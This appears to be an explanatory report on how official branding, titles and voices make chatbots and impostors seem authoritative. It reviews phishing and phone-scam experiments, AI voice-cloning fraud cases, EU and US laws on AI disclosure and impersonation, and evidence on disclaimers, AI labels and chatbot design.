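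Urgency leaves less time for checking, but it can also make people suspect a scam. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of targeted phishing emails written by AI, collected readers' comments on what made the messages convincing or suspicious. Of the comments on urgency or pressure that leaned one way, 52.4% were favourable and 47.6% were unfavourable. One reader said that a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking". Another asked, "Why must this be urgent? why the pressure?"

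Scammers isolate victims from people who might object. According to the FBI, they keep victims on the line and urge them not to tell family, friends or their bank. The evidence that isolation matters is fairly consistent but indirect, since none of it comes from measuring the effect of isolation in a scam. People obeyed less when they had dissenting or helpful colleagues around them, both in Milgram's laboratory and in the second hospital study, and the call in Kentucky failed once a colleague objected. Isolation is probably the part of a scam that a bystander can undo most easily.

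### Phishing emails that claim authority

Employers and universities send their own people harmless imitations of phishing emails, messages meant to steal passwords or get someone to open a dangerous link. The sender knows who received each email and who clicked, so these exercises provide the compliance rates that crime reports lack. Their results conflict on the effect of authority. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiments, including two large ones with opposite results.

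Ryan Wright and colleagues (2014) sent 2,624 students an email that directed them to a fake university portal and asked for their login details. They randomly assigned the students to 64 versions of the email, which combined six persuasion techniques in different ways. Appeals to liking, scarcity, reciprocity and what other people were doing increased compliance. An appeal to consistency had no effect, and an appeal to authority significantly reduced compliance. Wright and colleagues argue that techniques are more dangerous when they leave people feeling free to choose. Milgram's fourth prod, which told participants they had no choice but to go on, similarly failed to make them comply.

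Emma Williams and colleagues (2018) analysed nine simulated phishing emails that a large British public organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. Emails with signs of authority or urgency got more clicks, and authority had the stronger effect. But in focus groups at a separate company, employees said they relied on other things, such as whether the sender was authentic. As with Bickman's guard, people may respond to authority without naming it as a reason.

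The British study had far more people, but only nine emails. An email with an authoritative tone could also have had a more interesting subject or arrived on a busier day, and having more employees doesn't solve that problem. Wright's study is better evidence of cause and effect because it used random assignment. But its result may not apply to workplaces, because an employee who ignores an email from the boss may get into trouble, while a student has little to fear from ignoring one from the university's computer staff. Clicking a link is also a smaller step than typing in a password.

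Other experiments find that an email's relevance to the reader's life matters a great deal. Sanjay Goel and colleagues (2017) sent eight versions of a phishing email to 7,225 students. A message that threatened their course registration got 37.3% of recipients to click, compared with an average of 13.3% across all versions. The threat and the subject changed together, but Goel and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the subject, because framing a message as a loss or a gain had mixed effects. In an experiment by Gregory Moody and colleagues (2017) with 595 students, people clicked more often when they knew the sender, which suggests that a familiar sender can get people to click without claiming authority.

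Findings also conflict in studies where people sort real emails from fake ones. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) cites one study in which people were worst at spotting phishing emails that used authority. It also cites evidence that authority combined with scarcity aroused the most suspicion, in both genuine and fraudulent emails. People may therefore discard an institution's genuine messages if they sound stern and urgent.

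Criminals seem to think that claiming authority works. *Lumen* (2021), a paper on detecting persuasion in text, cites an analysis of about 200 phishing emails in which authority was the most common technique. That is only weak evidence that the technique works, because a claim of authority is easy to add. *Lumen* also describes an experiment that, contrary to Wright's, found authority highly effective with both young and old internet users.

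Hydari and colleagues' own data come from 17 simulated campaigns at an American university, which reached 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People clicked on 12.5% of the emails and then saw a page of advice on phishing. Despite the advice, clicking once made them 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next email, after adjustment for lasting differences between people. The tendency to repeat the mistake was weaker with authority cues and stronger with urgency cues. Perhaps people learn something from falling for a fake boss, while those who click because they are in a hurry are still in a hurry when the next email arrives. With only 17 emails, this explanation is tentative.

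### Cues that seem to confirm the claim

Anyone can claim authority, so a cue that appears to confirm the claim may matter more than the claim itself. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* with automated calls to 3,000 work telephones at Arizona State University. They randomly assigned the numbers to ten versions of a scam, which varied the caller's area code, voice, accent, story and claimed organisation. Each call asked for the last four digits of the person's Social Security number. The researchers recorded only whether someone pressed any digits, so a few people may have entered made-up ones.

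Two of the versions differed only in the caller ID. In both, a synthetic male voice claimed to speak for the university and said the university would withhold the person's pay. One call showed only a number, while the other also showed the name "W-2 Administration", after the American tax form for wages. The university's telephone staff had added this invented department to the internal directory because the real personnel department strongly objected to the use of its name.

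Tu and colleagues conclude that faking the caller ID had a significant effect on whether people gave up their digits. Their experiment comes closer than the studies of labelled AI advice to isolating the effect of an institution's name when a machine's voice gives the instruction and researchers record what people do. But the voice claimed to be calling from the same employer in both versions, and the fake caller ID added apparent confirmation from the university's own telephone system, which people had good reason to trust.

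The experiment is less informative about whose name works best. Calls in the name of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, used a different story from calls in the university's name, so the effect of the name can't be separated from that of the story. With 300 telephones per version, the experiment could also have missed modest effects of a voice or an accent.

Scammers can impersonate an official by cloning a voice, just as they can by displaying a name on a screen. In October 2026, police in Florida said that scammers had used a picture of Steve Moser, of the Osceola County Sheriff's Office, and an AI copy of his voice in a voicemail to a resident. Moser's rank is unclear. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) calls him the sheriff but also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff, and the local news story behind the report refers to a captain.

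Similar scams about jury duty and arrest warrants reached Georgia and Pennsylvania in the same week. Cole notes that the reports from those states don't explicitly mention cloning, though some describe callers who sounded like local officers. One confirmed clone is therefore not evidence of a national wave. Few residents know their sheriff's voice well enough for a copy to persuade them, so a clone may be little more convincing than a confident stranger who gives the right name.

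Employees know their chief executive's voice, or may think they do. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging three people with defrauding companies around the world. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the sum at $129 million in its headline and uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. Police had arrested the three in Spain and Britain between June and September, and the United States was seeking their extradition. No court has yet tested the allegations.

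ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports on an indictment alleging that a group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. The alleged victims include hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. Someone posing as the chief executive would allegedly ask an accounting employee for help with a confidential transaction, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes face on a call. A supposed lawyer from a major firm would then tell the employee where to send the money.

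A chief executive has a recognised right to give an employee orders, while an outside lawyer lends expertise and looks like an independent check. Confidentiality gave the employee a reason not to ask colleagues. Prosecutors say that one defendant played the lawyer with the help of a handwritten script, so much of the alleged fraud relied on ordinary acting.

Cole mentions another case, from February 2026, in which scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner and a private bank transferred $108 million. Scammers posing as executives or lawyers can obtain sums this large from people who are used to moving large amounts on instruction. It is unclear how much the cloned voices added, because nobody knows how many of the same employees would have paid after an email alone. A Federal Trade Commission rule already bans impersonating businesses and governments, but employees still have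 to judge whether a caller is genuine.

### Do genuine official chatbots help impostors?

Because many governments now use chatbots, people can no longer safely dismiss every chatbot that claims to speak for one. Suppose a resident receives five fake messages a year from bots using her city's name. If the city never sends any itself, she can safely ignore them all. If it sends 45, nine out of ten messages are genuine, so a habit of trusting them usually serves her well but leaves her vulnerable to the five fakes.

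The logic is sound, but none of the experiments described above tests it, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of 133 university employees in which those who relied more on the official IT support service were more likely to fall for simulated phishing. They may have been used to following IT's instructions, or they may have known little about computers and so needed more support. In another study, with 355 people, using technology without thinking made people more vulnerable mainly when the sender looked legitimate. Both results fit the argument, but neither study involved a chatbot.

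Familiarity with an institution can also protect people. Tu and colleagues surveyed people after telling them that the calls had been an experiment. Most survey respondents who had received a tax call said they already knew that the IRS wouldn't make such calls, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). Some of this may be hindsight, and people who felt foolish may have hung up before the survey. But their answer is plausible, because someone who knows how an agency behaves can notice when a caller behaves differently.

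The FBI tells the public that the authorities will never phone or text to demand payment or ask for personal information. This advice is useful only while real agencies follow it. A government chatbot that texted people first and asked for their Social Security numbers would weaken it, even if the purpose were honest, but one that only answers questions on an agency's website does not.

America.gov falls somewhere between these. People have to visit the site, but once it takes applications, they will get used to giving an official chatbot their personal details. A fake site could take advantage of that habit.

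An employer could test the argument directly. It could have a genuine chatbot send reminders to a random half of its staff for several months, and then send everyone a harmless fake message in the chatbot's name. If 12% of the staff who had never used the chatbot clicked, close to the average in Hydari and colleagues' data, and 15% of the others did, the employer would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.03² ≈ 2,030 people

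in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The university that Hydari and colleagues studied had more than enough employees for that, and was already sending them fake emails.

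## Laws on AI disclosure, official marks and claimed credentials

Most rules deal with false identity: a machine that passes for a person, a stranger who poses as an institution, software that seems to hold a professional licence, or a website that only looks official. Someone who clones a sheriff's voice to demand money commits a crime, for example, but a city usually breaks no law by displaying its name above its own chatbot's answer, even if the answer misstates housing law.

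### Saying that it is an AI

The European Union has the broadest disclosure rule. Article 50(1) of its AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn, by the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Goodwin explains in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) that the EU postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but not this one.

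The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the changes, did give some providers more time to meet a different duty, the Article 50(2) requirement that AI-generated content carry a machine-readable mark. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to the law firm William Fry, the provider of a chatbot that both talks to people and generates text got the extra months only for the marking. The regulation also postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, to December 2027.

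Under the Act, an organisation that has a chatbot developed and puts it into service under its own name is a "provider", even if it is not a technology company, so branding a chatbot can bring legal duties. According to Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, the provider duties extend to in-house chatbots.

Providers don't have to disclose the AI if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they were dealing with one. A phone agent that introduces itself as Ashley would probably not qualify for this exception. The Act also exempts some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but not systems that the public uses to report crimes. A European police force with a phone agent like the one in Boulder would therefore have to tell callers that the agent was an AI. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reports that businesses have found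 some of the Act's transparency duties open to interpretation.

To help with such cases, the European Commission approved guidelines on 20 July 2026. Under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated in November, describes them as adopted and offers the translations. The final version includes wording on AI agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

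A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act lets each member state decide how far its public bodies can be fined, so a ministry that hides that its chatbot is an AI may face no fine. The duty took effect only four months ago, so it has no enforcement record yet.

American states have narrower laws:

| Law | In effect since | When the operator must disclose the AI |
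|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Whenever it deals directly with people, unless its nature is obvious |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | When hiding it would help deceive someone into a purchase or a vote |
| Utah's AI law | May 2024, amended 2025 | When a consumer clearly asks, and unasked in some high-risk dealings with licensed professions |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | When a reasonable consumer could take it for a human |

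California's law also requires an intent to mislead, which is hard to prove. All three state laws were drafted mainly for sellers, so they probably don't cover a city chatbot that explains housing rules and sells nothing. This gap matters little in practice because governments tend to advertise their chatbots as AI, and the problem with New York's chatbot was not that business owners mistook it for a human clerk.

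### Posing as an institution

US federal law has punished people for posing as officials since long before chatbots existed. Under section 912 of the federal criminal code, anyone who pretends to be a federal officer and acts as one, or obtains money or anything else of value that way, can go to prison for up to three years. Section 506 sets a maximum of five years for forging an agency's seal. Section 713 allows up to six months for displaying the Great Seal or some other national emblems in a way that gives a false impression of government approval. A separate statute allows civil penalties for misleading uses of names such as "Social Security" and "Medicare".

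A scammer who speaks through a bot is unlikely to escape these laws, because he is still the one pretending. The laws apply less clearly when an agency runs the bot itself. If a federal agency called its chatbot "Officer Ashley", the title would be misleading, but Congress wrote section 912 to protect agencies from impostors, not to control how they name their software.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) impersonation rule took effect on 1 April 2024. It bans falsely posing as a government or business in commerce, as well as false claims of affiliation or endorsement. Such conduct was already illegal, but the rule now lets the agency seek refunds for victims and civil penalties, as the FTC explained when it announced the rule. The penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation.

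In April 2025 the agency reported that it had brought five cases in the rule's first year. The first was against a student-loan relief operation that had allegedly claimed ties to the Department of Education. That is few compared with the tens of thousands of complaints in the FBI's notice, although the two agencies count different things. Many impostors work from abroad under false names, and civil penalties have little effect on those who can't be found.

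For that reason the FTC also considered the companies whose tools impostors use. Its original proposal would have banned providing the "means and instrumentalities" for impersonation. Several commenters worried that the text didn't explain when this would apply, and some wanted it limited to companies that knew they were helping impostors. The commission left the provision out of the final rule and proposed a new version, which covered anyone who supplies goods or services and knows, or has reason to know, that impostors will use them. Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, noted that this version could affect AI companies and payment platforms. In December 2024 the FTC (2024) decided not to proceed with it.

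The case for the provision is that a few voice-cloning companies are much easier to find than thousands of callers. But "reason to know" is a vague standard for a company whose product also narrates audiobooks, and a cautious company might refuse honest customers.

The FTC also proposed a ban on impersonating individuals, citing AI-generated deepfakes. It kept that proposal separate when it dropped the toolmaker provision. The existing rule covers a caller who poses as a company's officer to cheat that company's staff, but not one who imitates a victim's grandson.

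### Claiming a licence

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the state's protections for health-care titles to AI. Companies that develop or deploy AI may not use terms that falsely indicate a health-care licence, either in advertising or in the system's output. The system also may not imply that its advice comes from a licensed human when it doesn't. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the boards that license doctors, nurses and other professions can act on it.

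A 2025 Oregon law reserves titles such as "registered nurse" for humans. Nevada bars AI companies from representing that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000. Illinois goes further and forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000. In Britain, the Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to falsely pretend to be a registered doctor, but Parliament wrote it with people in mind, and it is less clear how a court would treat a company whose chatbot claimed to be a doctor.

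One of the clearest enforcement cases concerns DoNotPay, an American company that advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. Under an order that became final in February 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop claiming that the service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The FTC used its ordinary power over deceptive advertising, so it needed no law about AI.

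How much harm these laws prevent is uncertain. In the experiment by Landrum and colleagues, giving an AI the title of nurse did not detectably increase its credibility, so banning the title might change little about what people believe. But the experiment didn't test a claim to hold a licence, which would be a more specific lie. The laws also protect the meaning of a title that patients use to choose whom to see.

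A ban on words also misses other ways a chatbot can seem qualified. Degachi and colleagues gave a chatbot a scientific style, which was enough to make it seem like a health expert even though it claimed no title. AB 489 covers terms, letters and phrases, but a regulator would struggle to write a similar rule against sounding like a doctor.

### Official addresses and official guidance

Governments can also restrict who uses official web addresses. In the United States, only verified public bodies can register a .gov address, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has run the registry since 2021. Britain restricts .gov.uk in a similar way. These restrictions make it hard for an impostor who copies a city's website to put the copy at an official address.

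Text messages are harder to protect. In July 2024 Singapore's government began sending its messages under a single name, "gov.sg", so that residents would have only one to remember. Impostors could still use the name on Apple's and Google's messaging services, and in November 2025 the authorities ordered both companies to prevent this. The effort is probably worthwhile, because the caller ID experiment at Arizona State University showed that an official-looking channel can be dangerous when impostors use it.

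Protecting an official channel lets people confirm who runs a chatbot, but not whether its answers are correct. New York City ran its business chatbot on a city .gov site.

Some governments also have guidance for departments that want to offer a chatbot. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) tells officials to identify automated responses clearly, for example with a line stating that an AI chatbot wrote the reply. Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, advises in its guide on generative AI that departments should tell people when they are dealing with an AI tool and consider offering another way to get in touch.

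Both documents concentrate on whether people know that they are talking to a machine. They give departments much less guidance on choosing between a plain name and an impressive one, or on how prominently to show their emblem. Canada's separate policy on federal identity favours more branding, since it requires departments to mark their communications with official symbols so that the public can recognise them. A Canadian department that followed all this advice would have a chatbot clearly identified as both an AI and a government service.

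### Calling AI "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, the day it launched America.gov, the White House issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", on websites and in correspondence, reports and other public communications. According to a clause quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies have no deadline for the switch, and documents already issued can keep the old wording.

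The order doesn't change which systems the law covers. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new term takes over the existing legal definition of AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter made the same point in November 2026. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people set, so a simple program that recommends which form to fill in could count as Super Intelligence. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

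Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that superintelligence, outside government, usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Someone who reads on a federal website that Super Intelligence will answer her question about Medicare could reasonably conclude that it knows more than any clerk. The name would then make the system seem more authoritative by implying expertise, without making its answer more accurate or binding. It could also weaken disclosure, because a visitor unfamiliar with the abbreviation "SI" may not realise that it means AI.

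The administration seems to have wanted to improve AI's image. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, describes the label as part of an effort to change the public narrative, and nothing in the order suggests that the label was meant to make people obey chatbots. It may not improve AI's image, though. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called it "a poor choice of new brand" and argued that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" sounds even more worrying. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, objects that the language around AI already emphasizes intelligence too much and artifice too little.

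Nobody appears to have measured whether the new name changes how people use official chatbots. Reporters have checked whether agencies use the name, and Giella found that they mostly do, but inconsistently. For example, a State Department page introduces an economic programme as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) provides the nearest experimental evidence. In its two studies, with 397 and 622 people, the word used for an automated decision system affected how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. "Super Intelligence" could plausibly have an effect too, but the studies tested more ordinary terms and didn't observe whether people followed advice. Because the president has personally promoted the term, reactions to it may also depend on what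 people think of him. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by eNCA, 58% of voters were dissatisfied with his approach to AI and 25% were satisfied. Engaged followership would predict that the label puts off the first group and appeals to the second.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read briefing packets that differed in how human-like they made AI sound. The same design could test the effect of the name by comparing packets that used "AI" with packets that used "Super Intelligence", ideally followed by a task in which people could act on a chatbot's wrong answer. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", but comparing state and federal chatbots would not isolate the name's effect, because they differ in many other ways.

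### A lawful chatbot with too much authority

New York's business chatbot would have had little trouble with any of these rules:

| What the rules are meant to prevent | New York's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Passing off an AI as a person | The city presented it as an AI chatbot |
| Posing as an institution | It really was the city's |
| Claiming a licence | It claimed none |
| Using an address that only looks official | It ran on the city's .gov site |

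Its answer about housing vouchers was still wrong, despite the city's promise of "trusted information", and an owner who relied on it would probably have had no legal claim against the city. A user could have known exactly where the answers came from and still badly misjudged how often they were right and whether the city would take responsibility for them.

Consumer law partly limits such promises by private companies. DoNotPay got into trouble because it had no evidence that its chatbot was as good as the name "robot lawyer" implied. But this kind of law does not govern how a federal agency describes its own services, so the White House can call the America.gov chatbot Super Intelligence without first showing that it performs better than a clerk.

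### Should the law close this gap?

The best argument for a new law is that agencies have little reason to correct the impression themselves. Customers can leave or sue a company whose chatbot gives bad advice, but residents can't choose another tax office, and a person who acts on its wrong answer normally bears the consequences. The Administrative Conference's recommendations would help, but they aren't binding.

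A law could forbid names that suggest superhuman ability or a human official's rank. It could require agencies to have evidence for claims such as "trusted information", as companies must for their advertising. Or it could require agencies to publish how often their chatbot is right on each subject, and to state beside each answer whether they will honour it.

One objection is that lawmakers would be regulating an effect that researchers have barely established. If other people resist official errors as well as the health workers in Rajasthan did, a law that made official chatbots look less official could leave people more exposed to mistakes.

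Making a city's chatbot look less official would also make it easier to fake. The city's seal and web address are residents' best means of telling the real service from an impostor.

A mandatory warning may not change behaviour, and even if it did, it could also do harm. If it made people act less often on right and wrong answers alike, the break-even formula would apply in reverse, and the warning would help only where mistakes are serious enough. The same notice could therefore do more harm than good on a page about library hours but be worthwhile on one about evictions.

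Enforcement against public bodies would also be awkward. The EU lets member states decide whether their public bodies can be fined, and a fine on a city comes out of its residents' taxes. An agency that feared penalties might close its chatbot. The Supreme Court worried in *Richmond* that making governments pay for wrong advice would have roughly this effect.

These objections are much stronger against rules on logos and warnings than against a duty to test. An agency could publish accuracy figures without anyone knowing how much authority its seal adds, and the seal would stay in place for people who need to recognise the real site. Few residents would read the figures, but journalists and lawyers would, and an agency that had to publish a poor result on tenancy law might stop its chatbot from answering tenancy questions. The tests need not be expensive, since Liu and colleagues tested ten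 models and an agency would have only one chatbot to test.

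## How deployers can limit the authority their AI appears to have

Deployers can correct a misleading impression before a law requires it. The usual remedies are a notice that the AI can make mistakes and a label that identifies text as AI-generated. Both are easy to add, but in experiments they have done little to change what people do.

### Disclaimers

In October 2023, researchers in Germany showed 508 adults a conversation in which a chatbot called ChatAI answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's, which warned that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be unreliable. The disclaimer lowered ratings of the chatbot's trustworthiness by about 0.14 standard deviations, and ratings of the information's credibility by slightly less. Neither drop was statistically significant, and both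 were below the 0.3 standard deviations the researchers chose in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

The experiment checked whether participants remembered being told about the chatbot's data, and 55% failed. Excluding them did not change the result, so inattention doesn't fully explain it. But the experiment only collected ratings, and everything the chatbot said was correct, so it can't show whether a disclaimer stops people from acting on a wrong answer.

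Two other experiments recorded people's decisions. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested that warning on medical students who were using ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses, and found that it did not change how readily they took the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered difficult reasoning and estimation questions, received advice from an AI model, and answered again. A disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer all reduced overreliance somewhat, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad.

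A disclaimer that makes people equally wary of right and wrong answers can be worse than no disclaimer. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, such a disclaimer casts doubt on nine right answers for every wrong one, so it helps only when a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good.

General warnings may also tell people little they don't already know. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked general warnings and preferred advice to check the results. Roughly three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time. That figure is probably too high, since two-thirds of participants in Degachi and colleagues'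 coffee experiment opened none of the sources.

More specific warnings can raise awareness without clearly changing behaviour. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged replies as, for example, overconfident, flattering or possibly invented. After two weeks, nearly all the users reported being more aware of potential harms from AI, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in their behaviour. With so few users, the study could have missed a moderate change.

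Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In one study they cite, such descriptions helped people notice errors in three kinds of task. A city could put a note beside its chatbot's answers on tenancy law saying that it got three in ten eviction questions wrong in the latest test. Unlike a permanent disclaimer, the note wouldn't appear beside answers about library hours, so people would have a reason to treat the two kinds of answer differently.

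### AI labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each person read a message about one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but some participants were told the author was an expert AI model, some were told it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

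The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less persuasion to 1.96 points more. Even at the low end of that interval, the label removed less than a fifth of the effect. Disbelief in the label can't explain the result, because 94.6% of those who saw it accepted it. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it, though nobody had to act on the message.

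*Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the label in this experiment described the author as an expert AI model trained in US policy. The word "expert" could have added as much authority as "AI" took away. A plainer label might reduce the apparent authority more. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found that AI labels made content seem less accurate, though with limited broader effects.

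Even a label that lowers credibility may not help people avoid errors. In an experiment with 433 readers of science texts, AI labels made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Labels can also reduce what people learn. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, a study of 1,500 people, those who knew from the start that AI had written a public health message retained 17% less of it, though the institution kept its credibility. Deployers should still say when people are dealing with AI, because it is honest and the law often requires it, but they can't count on the label to protect people from wrong answers.

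Some AI labels increase trust. The Government of Canada showed visitors to its website the same text with and without a note that AI had produced it, and 68% trusted the version with the note more. Participants had already picked the wording of the note they trusted most, which may have raised that figure. One wording stated that experts had reviewed and modified the text to ensure its accuracy, and many people liked the mention of experts. An agency can make that promise about a web page but hardly about a chatbot, which writes a new reply to every question.

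Standard information labels, similar to nutrition grades on food, can vary with the product. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, showed 102 people an imaginary smart fridge and voice assistant with labels for low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with the grade, and so did the extra price people said they would pay. People trusted unlabeled products about as much as those with the intermediate grade, so a deployer that publishes no label may get trust it hasn't earned. Text labels also produced more trust than graphical ones. However, participants only rated imaginary products, and nobody has shown that a similar grade for accuracy would change whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

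Disclaimers have changed ratings little, so the missing warning inside the German university's chatbot probably explains only a small part of why people trusted it more than ChatGPT.

### Matching each cue to a guarantee

If a warning does little to reduce a chatbot's apparent authority, the deployer can change the cues that create that authority. The deployer should first list every such cue a user sees, from the web address to the last line of a reply. Beside each cue, it should write what a reasonable user might conclude and what the institution guarantees. Where a user might expect more than the institution guarantees, the deployer can reword or remove the cue, or strengthen the guarantee.

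For an imaginary city's housing chatbot, part of the list might look like this:

| Cue | What a user may conclude | What the city guarantees | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City seal and web address | The city stands by every answer | It runs the chatbot but won't honour wrong answers | Keep the seal, and say beside each answer that it doesn't bind the city |
| "Trusted information" | Someone has checked the answers | Staff check the web pages the chatbot uses | "Answers generated by AI from city web pages" |
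| The name "Housing Officer Ana" | An official is handling the case | No official sees the conversation | "Housing chatbot" |
| "Reviewed by experts" | An expert has read this answer | Experts tested 500 answers in March | Give the date and result of the test |
| "You can evict him" | The answer fits this tenancy | The chatbot hasn't seen the lease | State the general rule and its main exceptions |

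Someone who can make commitments on the city's behalf, such as a lawyer or the head of the housing department, should fill in the column of guarantees. A designer may not know whether the city would waive a fine for someone who followed the chatbot's advice.

Deployers should test with users to find out which design features make their AI seem authoritative. According to the British Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the crown logo made the tool seem trustworthy to users, and some believed its answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. The designers deliberately made the chatbot look different from the rest of the site. They called it experimental, gave it an avatar and put an emoji in the welcome message. They also avoided images of magic and robots, which can obscure how the technology works.

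The team's first warnings, on the start page and then on a page of their own, didn't work well enough. The team replaced them with a series of timed messages in the chat, after which users had to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". Just under 80% of research participants then understood that answers could be inaccurate. This was much higher than before, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the team had also changed how it asked the question. People can also understand a risk and still not act on it, as the users of the browser tool showed.

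A friendly design may make people more likely to accept wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave wrong answers to three of them. A warm version of the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, while a neutral version gave the same information plainly. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm version (*p* = 0.03). The health workers in Rajasthan were also most easily misled by the chatbot they liked best.

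Degachi and colleagues found that people opened sources more often with a friendly chatbot than with a scientific one. The effect was fragile in both experiments, so a deployer shouldn't assume that an informal style is safer than an official one. A plain style, without jokes or academic vocabulary, seems the most sensible default until the deployer has tested its own chatbot.

Removing the seal altogether would rarely be wise, because residents need it to recognise the real service. The phrase "trusted information" does not help them do that.

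### Informing, advising and ordering

A chatbot can state a rule, recommend a course of action or tell someone to do something. For a tenant in New York, these might be:

- **Informing:** "A landlord needs a court order to evict someone who has lived in a home for 30 days or more."
- **Advising:** "Consider calling a tenants' helpline before you move out."
- **Ordering:** "Withdraw your complaint by Friday."

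A city's chatbot can give information freely if the information is good. It can give advice if the city is willing to explain the reasons and say who is responsible for the advice. Orders should come from staff or through a channel that people can verify, such as a signed letter or a message in a secure account. The chatbot may still explain an existing order to a tenant, as long as it directs them to the original. Emergencies are an exception, because waiting for a letter could be fatal.

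The limit is on orders because direct instruction had the strongest influence on obedience in the synthesis of Milgram's experiments. But a person gave those orders in a laboratory, and the comparisons of human and machine bosses suggest that people resist some orders from machines. Nobody has tested whether a city chatbot that avoids orders causes fewer people to act on its mistakes.

A chatbot that limits its own apparent authority should still make clear which duties are legally required. If the law sets a deadline for a tax return, writing "you might like to file by April" is dangerous because it makes the deadline sound optional. The chatbot should attribute the duty to its source, for example by saying that the tax code sets the deadline and linking to the section, so that readers know the obligation comes from the law rather than the chatbot.

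An AI's reply should also state any condition that decides the answer in its first sentence, even if this makes the reply sound less confident. When LITRG, a British group that gives tax guidance to people on low incomes, tested GOV.UK Chat, one answer began with a misleading line and only later told the user to check an income threshold. Someone who stopped after the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion.

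### Sources, staff and a list of forbidden requests

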